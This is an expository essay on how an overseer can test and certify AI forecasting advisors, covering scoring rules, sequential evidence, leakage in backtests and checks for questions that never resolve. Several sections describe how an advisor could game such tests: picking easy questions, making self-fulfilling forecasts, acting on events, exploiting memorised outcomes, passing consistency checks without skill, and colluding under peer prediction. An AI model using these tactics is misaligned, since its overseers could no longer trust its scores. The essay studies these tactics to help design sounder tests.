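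Even without the division, proper scores are not all equivalent. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model, each with one of five strictly proper rules, and tested the copies on 965 questions. The average gap between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies was 11.0 percentage points before training, 4.3 after training with the log score, and 9.5 after training with a rule that mainly penalises errors near 50%. The main comparison used only one training run per rule, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

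### Choosing the questions

An advisor that chooses its own questions can pass the test by answering only easy ones. Suppose 300 of the regulator's 1,000 plants are closed for the year, but the reference predictor still gives each of them a 1% risk of an accident. An advisor that has only looked up which plants are closed can forecast 0% for those and skip the rest. When none of the 300 has an accident, the likelihood ratio is (1/0.99)³⁰⁰, or about 20 to 1 in the advisor's favor.

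The first advisor's average lead in Brier score is 0.0001 per question answered, which is larger than the 0.000064 expected of the advisor that correctly identifies the riskier half. The regulator can correct this by choosing the plants itself and treating each skipped plant as a tie. Averaged over all 1,000 plants, the first advisor's lead falls to 0.00003.

If skipped questions count as ties, an advisor is not penalised for admitting ignorance. An honest advisor also has no reason to skip a question on which it disagrees with the reference predictor, because it expects to gain by answering.

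Requiring the advisor to answer every question does not fix the likelihood ratio, because copying the reference predictor's forecast has the same effect on the ratio as skipping the question. The advisor could answer all 1,000 questions, copy the 1% forecast at the open plants, and still reach 20 to 1. The regulator has to correct the reference predictor or leave the closed plants out of the test.

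The tester should also collect all the forecasts before the first outcome, as Witkowski and colleagues assume. Otherwise, an advisor that has fallen behind can gamble on the remaining questions, as the forecaster does in Pomatto's coin-flip example.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

So far, we have assumed that the advisor's forecasts don't affect events. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study "performative" forecasts, which do affect events, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes the probability will be once the forecast is public.

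Suppose an event has a 70% chance if the public forecast is 70%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance by 0.2 points. The only honest forecast is 70%, with an expected Brier score of 0.210. But a forecast of 77% raises the true chance to 71% and has an expected score of 0.207. Exaggerating improves the advisor's expected score because it makes the outcome more predictable.

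The effect can be much larger. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If p is the forecast, the chance of a run is

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest, but a forecast of 100% gets the best (lowest) expected Brier score. Forecasting 100% makes the chance of a run 94.6% and gives an expected score of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10%.

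Rewarding an advisor for its lead over a reference predictor makes this worse. If the reference predictor forecasts 10%, an advisor that also forecasts 10% has no lead. By forecasting 100% instead, the advisor would gain an expected lead of 0.71, mostly because its forecast would help cause a run and the reference predictor would then score badly. Subtracting the reference predictor's score is harmless only if the advisor's forecasts cannot change the outcome.

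A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the regulator inspects any plant with a forecast risk above 1.5%, and an inspection cuts a plant's risk from 1.8% to 0.5%. A forecast of 1.8% is then too high because it triggers an inspection, while a forecast of 0.5% is too low because the plant isn't inspected and its risk stays at 1.8%. No forecast is accurate, and an advisor may score worse for giving a useful warning.

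Choosing another scoring rule only partly solves the problem. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some proper scoring rules keep the error as small as the tester likes, if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, and no rule can limit the error this way for questions with three or more possible answers.

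Another remedy is to change how a model learns. If training holds the chance of the event fixed while adjusting the forecast, then updates the chance to reflect the new forecast and repeats, the forecast can settle on an honest value. In the bank example, a forecast that started at 50% would settle at 10%, and one that started at 70% would settle at 90%. Both are honest, but the starting point would determine whether the bank was likely to survive. Training on past events, as Turtel and colleagues and Ye and colleagues do, avoids the problem during training because the forecasts can't change what has already happened.

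Tests are safer if they use events that the forecasts cannot affect, or if the forecasts stay sealed until the outcomes are known. The regulator could seal the forecasts for 500 randomly chosen plants and use only the reference predictor to decide which of those to inspect, but it would then go a year without the advisor's warnings about them. Sealing also works only if the advisor cannot influence events in other ways. An AI agent that can send emails or place trades might be able to make its own forecasts come true.

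## Rare and delayed outcomes

A comparative test needs outcomes, and the regulator sees only about ten accidents a year. Whether ten a year is enough depends on how much each forecast adds to the likelihood ratio on average.

### How many outcomes a certificate needs

Let a be the advisor's forecast and r the reference predictor's. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio changes by ln(a/r) if the event happens and by ln((1 − a)/(1 − r)) if it doesn't. If the advisor's forecast is correct, the average change is

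D = a × ln(a/r) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − r))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. After n questions the expected log ratio is n × D. An overseer who wants to limit false certificates to a share α requires a ratio of 1/α, so the expected log ratio reaches the threshold after about

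n = ln(1/α)/D

questions. If α is 5%, the required ratio is 20 and ln(20) is about 3.

D is 0.0026 nats at the plants where the advisor correctly forecasts 1.8% instead of 1%, and 0.0048 nats at the plants where it correctly forecasts 0.2%. The average is 0.0037 nats.

| Comparison | Average D (nats) | Forecasts needed for 20 to 1 | Events expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% against 50% | 0.082 | 36 | 25 |
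| 1.8% or 0.2% against 1% | 0.0037 | 800 | 8 |
| The same, but accidents are 100 times rarer | 0.000037 | 81,000 | 8 |

The number of accidents needed is the same in the last two rows because each accident adds about 0.37 nats on average, however rare accidents are. For a disaster that happens somewhere in the world once a decade, waiting for eight would take 80 years.

Certifying an advisor takes fewer plants when the advisor knows more. If accidents are 100 times rarer but the advisor can identify the 1% of plants that will have 90% of them, each accident provides an average of 3.8 nats of evidence. Certification then takes fewer than 8,000 plants, with less than one accident expected among them.

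In *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) treat a test as a series of bets against the reference predictor and measure the evidence by the accumulated winnings. If the advisor is right, the likelihood ratio is the bet whose winnings grow fastest. A more sophisticated test of the same hypothesis would therefore not need much less data, at least if it also works by betting, which is a reason to take the rule seriously.

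The rule gives only about even odds of passing, because the actual ratio is as likely to be behind schedule as ahead of it. With 800 plants, the advisor reaches 20 to 1 about half the time. For a 90% chance it needs about 2,000 plants, or two years of data. The forecaster who says 70% against 50% needs about 95 questions instead of 36 for the same chance. (ForecastBench's superforecasters have only 57 resolved market questions.)

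Accidents that don't happen also count as evidence. Suppose 372 of the plants that the advisor called safe go a year without an accident. The chance of this is 47% if each plant's annual risk is 0.2%, but only 2.4% if it is 1%, so these plants alone give a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 in favor of the lower risk.

All of these figures assume that outcomes are independent. Suppose the plants share boilers in pairs, so that both plants in a pair have an accident or neither does. The second plant in each pair adds no information, so the regulator needs 1,600 plants instead of 800. If the regulator doesn't know about the boilers and multiplies the ratios for all the plants, the result is the square of the correct ratio. An apparent 20 to 1 is then really about 4.5 to 1, and the limit on false certificates rises from 5% to 22%.

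An advisor can deliberately exploit correlated questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster that guesses who will win an evenly matched election and bases all its other political forecasts on that guess. Suppose ten questions depend on the result, and the reference predictor assigns 50% to each answer while the advisor assigns 80% to the answers its guess implies. If the guess is correct, the advisor's likelihood ratio over the reference predictor is 1.6¹⁰, or about 110 to 1. An advisor that knows nothing about politics would achieve this half the time, so the overseer should count the ten questions as one.

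### Scoring only the disasters

Although accidents carry so much of the evidence, a regulator short of time can't reliably judge an advisor by looking only at the plants that had one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that when people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe, as the public often does, the best strategy is to predict calamity every time.

Suppose an ignorant advisor assigns a 1.8% probability of an accident to each of the 1,000 plants, and ten of them have accidents. On those ten plants, its likelihood ratio against the reference predictor's flat 1% forecast is 1.8¹⁰, or 357 to 1. Including the other 990 plants brings the ratio down to about 0.12, which favours the reference predictor by more than eight to one.

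Selecting cases by outcome is also unfair to good forecasters. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes that extreme events will then seem under-predicted, even if the forecasts were calibrated. The advisor that knows the plants' true rates never gives a risk above 1.8%, so anyone who looked only at the accidents would conclude it missed them all.

An overseer can safely restrict the test to cases chosen using only information available when the forecasts were made. Henzi and Ziegel, for example, compare two rainfall models only on days when at least one of them gave heavy rain a 50% chance or more. The regulator could test the advisor only on plants where the two forecasts differ, since the others don't change the likelihood ratio.

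### Watching the evidence as it arrives

With outcomes this slow, the regulator will want to check the results every year and stop once they are convincing. Ordinary significance tests are not valid when used this way. In a simulation, Henzi and Ziegel compared two equally good forecasters with a standard test that should wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. When the test could be stopped at any of three extra checks before the planned end, the error rate was 12%. More checks raised it to as much as 15%.

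The likelihood ratio does not have this problem when outcomes arrive one after another. If the reference predictor is right, the ratio cannot grow on average, even if the overseer plans to stop when it reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The 5% limit on false certificates therefore holds however often the overseer checks the ratio, and the overseer doesn't have to fix the number of questions in advance.

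The rule of thumb also approximates the average number of questions needed if the overseer stops as soon as the ratio reaches 20. For a forecaster who correctly says 70% when the reference predictor says 50%, that average is between 36 and 41. It is slightly above 36 because the last outcome usually takes the ratio a little past the threshold.

An e-process extends this idea to other hypotheses. It is a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, whenever the observer decides to stop. Overseers need this because rejecting the hypothesis that the reference predictor is exactly right does not establish that the advisor is better. Three hypotheses that the regulator might want to reject are:

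| Hypothesis to reject | Plants needed for 20 to 1 | Accidents expected |
|---|---|---|
| The reference predictor's probabilities are right | 800 | 8 |
| The reference predictor has at least as good an expected Brier score at every plant | 2,600 | 26 |
| The reference predictor has at least as good a Brier score on average | 5,600 | 56 |

The second row uses an e-process from Henzi and Ziegel. If the advisor forecasts 1.8% and the reference predictor forecasts 1%, the reference predictor has the better expected Brier score whenever the true risk is below 1.4%, the midpoint of the two forecasts. The test therefore compares the advisor's forecast with 1.4% instead of 1%, and evidence accumulates more slowly because the gap is smaller.

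The third row uses an e-process from *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*:

E = exp(λ × L − ψ(λ) × V), where ψ(λ) = [−ln(1 − cλ) − cλ]/c²

L is the advisor's total lead in Brier score so far. V measures how much the lead has varied, by adding up the squared difference between the lead on each question and the average lead on earlier questions. λ sets the size of the test's bets, and c is twice the largest lead possible on one question. The regulator knows c before the year begins, because the two sets of forecasts determine it. The 5,600-plant figure assumes the best choice of λ, so in practice the test would take somewhat longer.

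The difference between the last two rows matters when the advisor is good only some of the time. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* describes a forecaster that is slightly better than its rival every seventh day and much worse on the other six. With enough data, a test of the second hypothesis will reject it, because the rival is not better every day. An overseer would be mistaken to replace the rival on this basis, since the rejection shows only that the advisor is sometimes worth consulting. Henzi and Ziegel recommend their test for checking that a new method beats an established one in at least some situations, which they call a minimal requirement.

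*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* also provides confidence sequences. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value on one date chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence gives a new interval after each outcome, with a 95% chance that every interval contains the true average lead up to that outcome.

The paper applies both tools to 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing betting odds with the forecasts of the statistics website FiveThirtyEight. By the end, the e-process was at 2,979 in favour of the betting odds. The confidence sequence put their average lead in Brier score between 0.0006 and 0.0027, but it took about 10,000 games, or four seasons, to rule out a lead of zero. Baseball has about 2,500 games a year, all with a result, whereas few of the questions on which an overseer needs advice come up that often.

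A test that remains valid no matter when it is stopped is less likely to detect a real difference than a test with a fixed number of questions, as Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge. In their study of rainfall forecasts at four European airports, though, the two kinds of test mostly led to the same conclusions.

### When outcomes lag behind forecasts

So far, each outcome has arrived before the next forecast. Now suppose that every January the advisor forecasts whether each plant will have an accident in the next five years. The forecasts made in 2027 and 2028 both cover 2028 to 2031, so an accident in 2030 would count towards both. Multiplying the two ratios would then count the same evidence twice.

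One solution is to separate the forecasts into streams so that the forecast periods within each stream don't overlap. If five-year forecasts are made every year, there are five streams. The first contains the forecasts made in 2027, 2032 and so on, and the second contains those made in 2028, 2033 and so on. The overseer multiplies ratios only within a stream and then averages the five products. Henzi and Ziegel prove that this average is a valid measure of evidence on a fixed date.

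Stopping early is harder, because some forecasts will still be waiting for their outcomes. If the overseer stops because of a bad year, that year may also affect the pending forecasts. There are three ways to deal with this:

- The overseer can wait for the pending outcomes and include them, whatever they turn out to be.
- The overseer can stop only if the evidence would stay above the threshold in the worst case. Henzi and Ziegel give a formula for how far above the threshold it has to be.
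- The overseer can discount the evidence. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, take the highest value that each stream has reached and shrink it with a function called an adjuster before averaging.

A standard adjuster turns a ratio of x into (x − 1 − ln x)/(ln x)². This reduces 20 to about 1.8, and a stream needs a ratio of about 950 before it counts as 20. Because ratios grow exponentially when the advisor is right, reaching 950 takes only about 2.3 times as many forecasts as reaching 20. Choe and Ramdas prove that any general method that starts from the highest value reached must apply some discount of this kind. They also simulated a test of whether data are random without the discount, and stopped it based on information that the test was not designed to allow for. Its average value was 1.39, when it should have been at most 1.

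The cost of a lag is clear from the rainfall data for Frankfurt. One model uses the amount of disagreement between weather simulations and the other ignores it. The Brier scores in this table are from Henzi and Ziegel, and the evidence is from *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, for the claim that the first model is better on average:

| Days ahead | Brier score, first model | Brier score, second model | Evidence for the first model |
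|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.114 | over 100 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.122 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.127 | 0.132 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.161 | 0.163 | 0.2 |

The first model's lead is about the same for one-day and two-day forecasts, but the evidence for it almost disappears at two days. This is because the test uses the weakest stream, and each stream has only a fraction of the data. Averaging the streams instead gives about 70 for two-day forecasts, but that supports only the weaker claim that the first model is better in at least one stream.

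### Testing on past questions

The quickest way to avoid waiting for outcomes is a backtest, in which the advisor forecasts events that have already happened, using only what people knew beforehand. An AI system can answer thousands of such questions in a day. The danger is leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the advisor.

Leakage is especially harmful when events are rare. Suppose the advisor has memorized one accident from its training data but knows nothing else about the plants. It gives that plant a 50% risk and copies the reference predictor's 1% everywhere else. Its likelihood ratio is 50 to 1, well above the threshold. A simple formula doesn't memorize accidents, so leakage helps only the advisor.

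Paleka and colleagues describe several kinds of leakage:

- The choice of questions can reveal the answer. Suppose a backtest in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester could know the answer already only if it was no.
- Questions written afterwards from news reports can be too specific. One asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have thought to ask this unless something had happened there.
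- Search engines return pages with the wrong date. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, found a page that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October.
- Search engines also rank old pages using newer knowledge. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.
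- A model may know about events after its stated training cut-off. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its cut-off as October 2023. When told that the cut-off was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. Paleka and colleagues note that this could have been a guess, because the press had discussed a possible visit in October.

These problems affect many published test questions. Paleka and colleagues estimate that a forecaster could deduce the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set, and at least 10% in another, from the fact that the questions had already resolved. In a third data set, made from news reports, even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of the questions right by exploiting shortcuts in them.

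Hiding names can help if the advisor might recognise a case. In *From Checker to Forecaster*, Manchuliantsau (2026) asked an AI model to rank 21 start-up companies by their prospects, using descriptions from years earlier. The model ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 76% of the time when it could see the companies' names, and 68% of the time when it could not. With so few companies, the difference could be due to chance, and some anonymous descriptions may still have been recognisable.

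A more thorough remedy for the problems with search is to save the documents when the questions are first asked. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) presents Bench to the Future 2, which contains 1,417 questions from October 2025 that had resolved by December. Each question comes with about 10,000 web pages, and AI systems can search only these pages, so they can take the same test months apart without seeing newer ones.

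Liptay and colleagues state that the test can detect differences in Brier score as small as 0.004. This seems to be a best case, because the narrowest 95% interval they report for a difference between two forecasters extends about 0.0045 either side of the estimate, and most extend 0.006 to 0.010. The test can still separate the leading systems of early 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.143, a statistically significant difference.

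A frozen collection cannot remove what a model learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, which has a training cut-off of January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025. Each collection therefore becomes unsuitable for newer models once their training data cover the same period, as had already happened to the first version of Bench to the Future for most leading models. Paleka and colleagues suggest using a model's release date as the safe limit. A regulator following this advice could test a newly released advisor only on accidents that had happened since its release, so the backtest would save very little waiting.

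### Quick questions as stand-ins

The overseer can instead test the advisor on events that happen sooner or more often. Suppose 10% of the plants have a small fire each year, and the advisor can sort plants by fire risk as well as it sorts them by the risk of a serious accident. It would sort them into one group with an 18% risk of fire and another with a 2% risk. Against a flat forecast of 10%, the advisor would need about 75 plants to reach 20 to 1, compared with 800 for serious accidents.

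But the certificate would cover only fires. To rely on it for serious accidents, the regulator has to assume that an advisor that beats the reference predictor on quick, common events will also beat it on slow, rare ones. The advisor might predict fires well because it recognises careless housekeeping, while serious accidents come from design faults that it cannot detect.

The largest attempt to connect the two kinds of question is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, over periods from a couple of years to the rest of the century. The Institute describes the first results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which covers the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes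 are known.

Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, whose average accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend formula.

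Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the long-term risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried about the rest of the century as the least accurate.

An overseer could not have used these near-term scores to decide whose long-term estimates to trust. Skill may still carry over, since nobody yet knows who is right about the long-term risks. If it carried over strongly, we might expect the better forecasters to cluster around one view. But the test for this was weak because it had only 38 questions and the participants were similar in accuracy, with just 0.18 standard deviations separating the best group from the worst.

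A stand-in also has to be a question on which the forecasters disagree, because D is zero when they give the same forecast. In the tournament, the two groups disagreed most clearly about AI. These are the average probabilities that they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
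| AI score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour. But all four outcomes happened because AI improved faster than either group expected. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the specialists.

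Some evidence suggests that skill carries over. Superforecasters, who earned that title on earlier questions, matched specialists in the specialists' own fields in the tournament, on questions that took up to three years to resolve. But many of those questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A formula that never predicts change does well on such questions, even though it would miss every disaster.

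Weather forecasts provide a counterexample. Henzi and Ziegel report Brier scores for two models of rainfall in Brussels. IDR is a general-purpose method, and HCLR is designed for rainfall.

| Days ahead | IDR | HCLR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.117 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 0.134 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 0.152 | 0.145 |
| 5 | 0.171 | 0.161 |

IDR is clearly better one day ahead and clearly worse five days ahead, even though the subject, place and models are the same. Someone who chose between the models using next-day forecasts, because those are quickest to check, would have picked the wrong one for planning the week.

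AI systems may have a similar weakness with rare events. Liptay and colleagues asked expert human forecasters to review 130 of Claude Opus 4.6's worst forecasts, and the experts found serious reasoning errors in 24. One recurring error was relying on past frequencies after something had disrupted the process that produced them. An advisor that makes this error could pass a test based on common events in normal times, but it would be least reliable when a rare event was becoming more likely.

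The regulator can check the assumption gradually. If several advisors forecast both fires and serious accidents, it can issue provisional certificates based on the fire forecasts, and later see whether the advisors that did best on fires also did best on accidents. The Forecasting Research Institute plans a similar comparison when the next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. It should show whether the people who forecast well over three years also did so over eight.

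## Questions whose outcome never arrives

Suppose the regulator has closed 1,000 old plants and wants to know which had a hidden design flaw. Dismantling a plant to check would cost more than the answer is worth, so the regulator never learns the outcome. The advisor and the reference predictor each label every plant "flawed" or "sound", and their labels match for 58% of them.

One explanation is that the advisor is right 90% of the time, the reference predictor is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of plants. But the same reports would also fit if the truth were reversed, so that every flawed plant was sound and every sound plant was flawed. The advisor would then be right only 10% of the time and the reference predictor 40%. Any test that uses only the reports must give the same verdict in both cases, so unless that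 verdict is inconclusive, it is wrong in one of them.

Knowing how common flaws are doesn't show whether the advisor can tell which plants are riskier. If it puts the risk at 1.8% in one half of the plants and 0.2% in the other, the true rates could be the other way round and the overall rate would still be 1%.

Adding a third forecaster gets surprisingly close to an answer. Define a forecaster's edge as twice its accuracy minus 1, so that 90% accuracy is an edge of 0.8 and coin-tossing is an edge of 0. If mistakes are independent and equally likely at flawed and sound plants, then for any two forecasters

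2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = product of their edges

Suppose the first forecaster agrees with the second at 74% of plants and with the third at 66%, and the second and third agree at 62%. The products of their edges are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and the square of the first forecaster's edge is 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64, so its edge is either 0.8 or −0.8. The three forecasters are right either 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, or 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. If the regulator assumes that at least one of them beats a coin toss, only the first set of accuracies is possible.

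Assuming that mistakes are independent is more dangerous. Suppose the second and third forecasters are copies of one AI model and give identical labels, which are right 80% of the time. The same calculation then puts the copies' accuracy at 100% and the first forecaster's at 74% instead of 90%, so the regulator would rank them in the wrong order.

Every method for questions without outcomes therefore needs some assumption that ties reports to the truth:

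| Method | What replaces the outcome | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | The rules of probability | More consistent forecasters are also more accurate |
| Reciprocal scoring | The median forecast of a skilled panel | The panel is close to the truth |
| Peer prediction | Another forecaster's answer | Answers are related because of the truth, and the others are honest |
| Self-resolving market | The last forecast in a sequence | Later forecasters have enough independent evidence to work out the truth |

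In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding truthful answers to questions whose outcome never arrives, and finds that the evidence for them is limited and generally weak. Lehmann also points out that some outcomes arrive but make the reward worthless. If a firm pays its forecaster only after the quarter ends, the forecaster's best strategy is to report a zero chance of bankruptcy, because a bankrupt firm won't pay anyway.

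### Checking forecasts against each other

An overseer who cannot check a forecast against the world can still check whether several forecasts are consistent with each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the overseer cannot tell which from this check alone.

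Their main test subject was Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. When a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, these changes moved Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. A program that rated every position as even would pass this check while knowing nothing about chess. So although inconsistency proves that a forecaster has made an error, it doesn't prove that the forecaster knows less than a more consistent rival.

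The simplest rule for probability forecasts is that the chance of an event happening and the chance of it not happening must add up to 1. Suppose a forecaster puts them at 50% and 60%. Someone could then sell the forecaster a bet on each outcome that pays $1 if it wins, for 50 cents and 60 cents. The seller would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happened.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure violations by this kind of guaranteed profit, but with log scores instead of dollars. If p is the forecast for the event and q is the forecast for its not happening, the violation is

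V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

V, the largest lead in total log score that a second forecaster could guarantee over the first, is about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%. The second forecaster gets this lead by forecasting about 45% and 55%. So a comparative test needs no outcome in one narrow case. But the second forecaster has only done arithmetic on the first's forecasts, and its lead is guaranteed only for the two forecasts together, since 45% scores worse than 50% if the event happens.

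The paper counts a pair as a failure if V is 0.01 or more. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model released in 2024, failed on more than half of the pairs. But the threshold is too lenient for rare events. If a forecaster gives a plant a 0.2% chance of an accident and a 98.8% chance of no accident, its answers imply accident risks of 0.2% and 1.2%. These differ by a factor of six, but V is only 0.004.

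Consistency would be more useful if it predicted accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested whether it does, using ten kinds of consistency check and two sets of questions that had already resolved. The table gives some of the correlations between models' inconsistency and their Brier scores. A positive number means that less consistent models tended to be less accurate.

| Measure | 242 questions from forecasting sites | 1,000 questions from news reports |
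|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general academic test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The last row is for comparison. Stronger models tend to be better at everything, so some correlation is inevitable, and the combined checks do only slightly better than an ordinary exam. (A second way of measuring violations gives higher combined correlations, 0.85 and 0.66.) The conditional-probability check does much better than the exam, but it stands out among ten checks tested on a small set of models, so part of its lead may be luck.

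Even a strong correlation among existing models would not protect the overseer from an advisor that aims to pass the checks. Answering 50% to everything satisfies seven of the ten. A forecaster that treats unrelated events as independent coin tosses, and calculates the probabilities of their combinations accordingly, can satisfy all ten. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that corrects its own contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it used to correct itself, but not reliably more accurate. They warn that a model could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting better.

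They have also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Once the outcomes are known, researchers will be able to test whether consistency predicted accuracy several years ahead.

### Predicting what a skilled panel will say

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to score forecasters without an outcome, by rewarding them more the closer they come to the median forecast of a separate group with a strong record. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using this method for long-range scenarios that nobody can score objectively.

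The 2021 study tested the reward on questions that did resolve. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another for prizes based on closeness to a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a control group had no reward for accuracy. The errors below are in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better.

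| Group | People | Median error, central estimates | Median error, full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accuracy reward | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For central estimates, scoring against the panel worked as well as scoring against outcomes (p = 0.40) and clearly better than no accuracy reward (p = 0.001). For the full range of estimates, however, scoring against outcomes worked better (p = 0.03).

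This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. But Lehmann notes that the participants may have assumed the superforecasters knew much more than they themselves did, in which case their best guess about the panel would also have been their best guess about the truth. An overseer with a highly capable advisor faces the opposite situation, because the advisor may know more than the panel.

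An advisor scored by squared distance from a panel's forecast does best by matching the panel, as under ForecastBench's old rule for unresolved questions. If the panel will say that a plant's risk is 1% and the advisor knows that it is 1.8%, the advisor receives a penalty of 0.000064 for reporting 1.8% and none for reporting 1%. No advisor can beat the panel, because the panel serves as both the reference predictor and the outcome.

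Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a forecaster who has read a relevant article in an uncommon language and expects the other team to have missed it. They suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This helps when the advisor's advantage is a document that someone else could find, but not when it is an ability that nobody on the panel has.

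An AI advisor may be able to find the panel's forecasts instead of predicting them. Paleka and colleagues point out in their paper on evaluation pitfalls that human forecasts often appear in a model's training data or search results, so the panel's forecasts would have to stay private.

A panel can also be wrong. In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of forecasters with strong records predicted how American policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, and each team's reward depended on the other's median. The teams ranked 13 policies and policy combinations very similarly (correlation 0.83). Nobody can check those rankings directly, but the total number of deaths became known. The forecasters' median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. Scoring the teams against each other would not have penalised an error they shared.

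### Predicting a peer's answer

An even simpler rule pays two forecasters whenever their answers match. Lehmann explains the drawback with a game in which two strangers label the same picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write only "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a subtler rule called peer prediction, which rewards a forecaster if its answer helps predict someone else's. Suppose half of the closed plants are flawed, and AI systems A and B each have a separate clue that is right 80% of the time. If A's clue indicates a flaw, the chance that B's does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If A's clue indicates a sound plant, the chance that B's indicates a flaw is 32%.

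The tester converts A's report into a forecast of B's. If A reports "flawed", the tester forecasts a 68% chance that B will also report "flawed". If A reports "sound", the tester puts that chance at 32%. A's penalty is the Brier score of the forecast, with B's report as the outcome.

| What the systems do | A's expected penalty |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.218 |
| A reports the opposite of its clue, B is honest | 0.347 |
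| Both report the opposite of their clues | 0.218 |
| Both always say "flawed" | 0.102 |

If B is honest, A should be honest too. But the third row is the label swap again, and it costs the systems nothing. The fourth row is worse for the tester, since both systems do better by ignoring their clues entirely. The tester also has to know the figures of 50% and 80% in advance. (A related method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, avoids this by also asking each person to predict how others will answer.)

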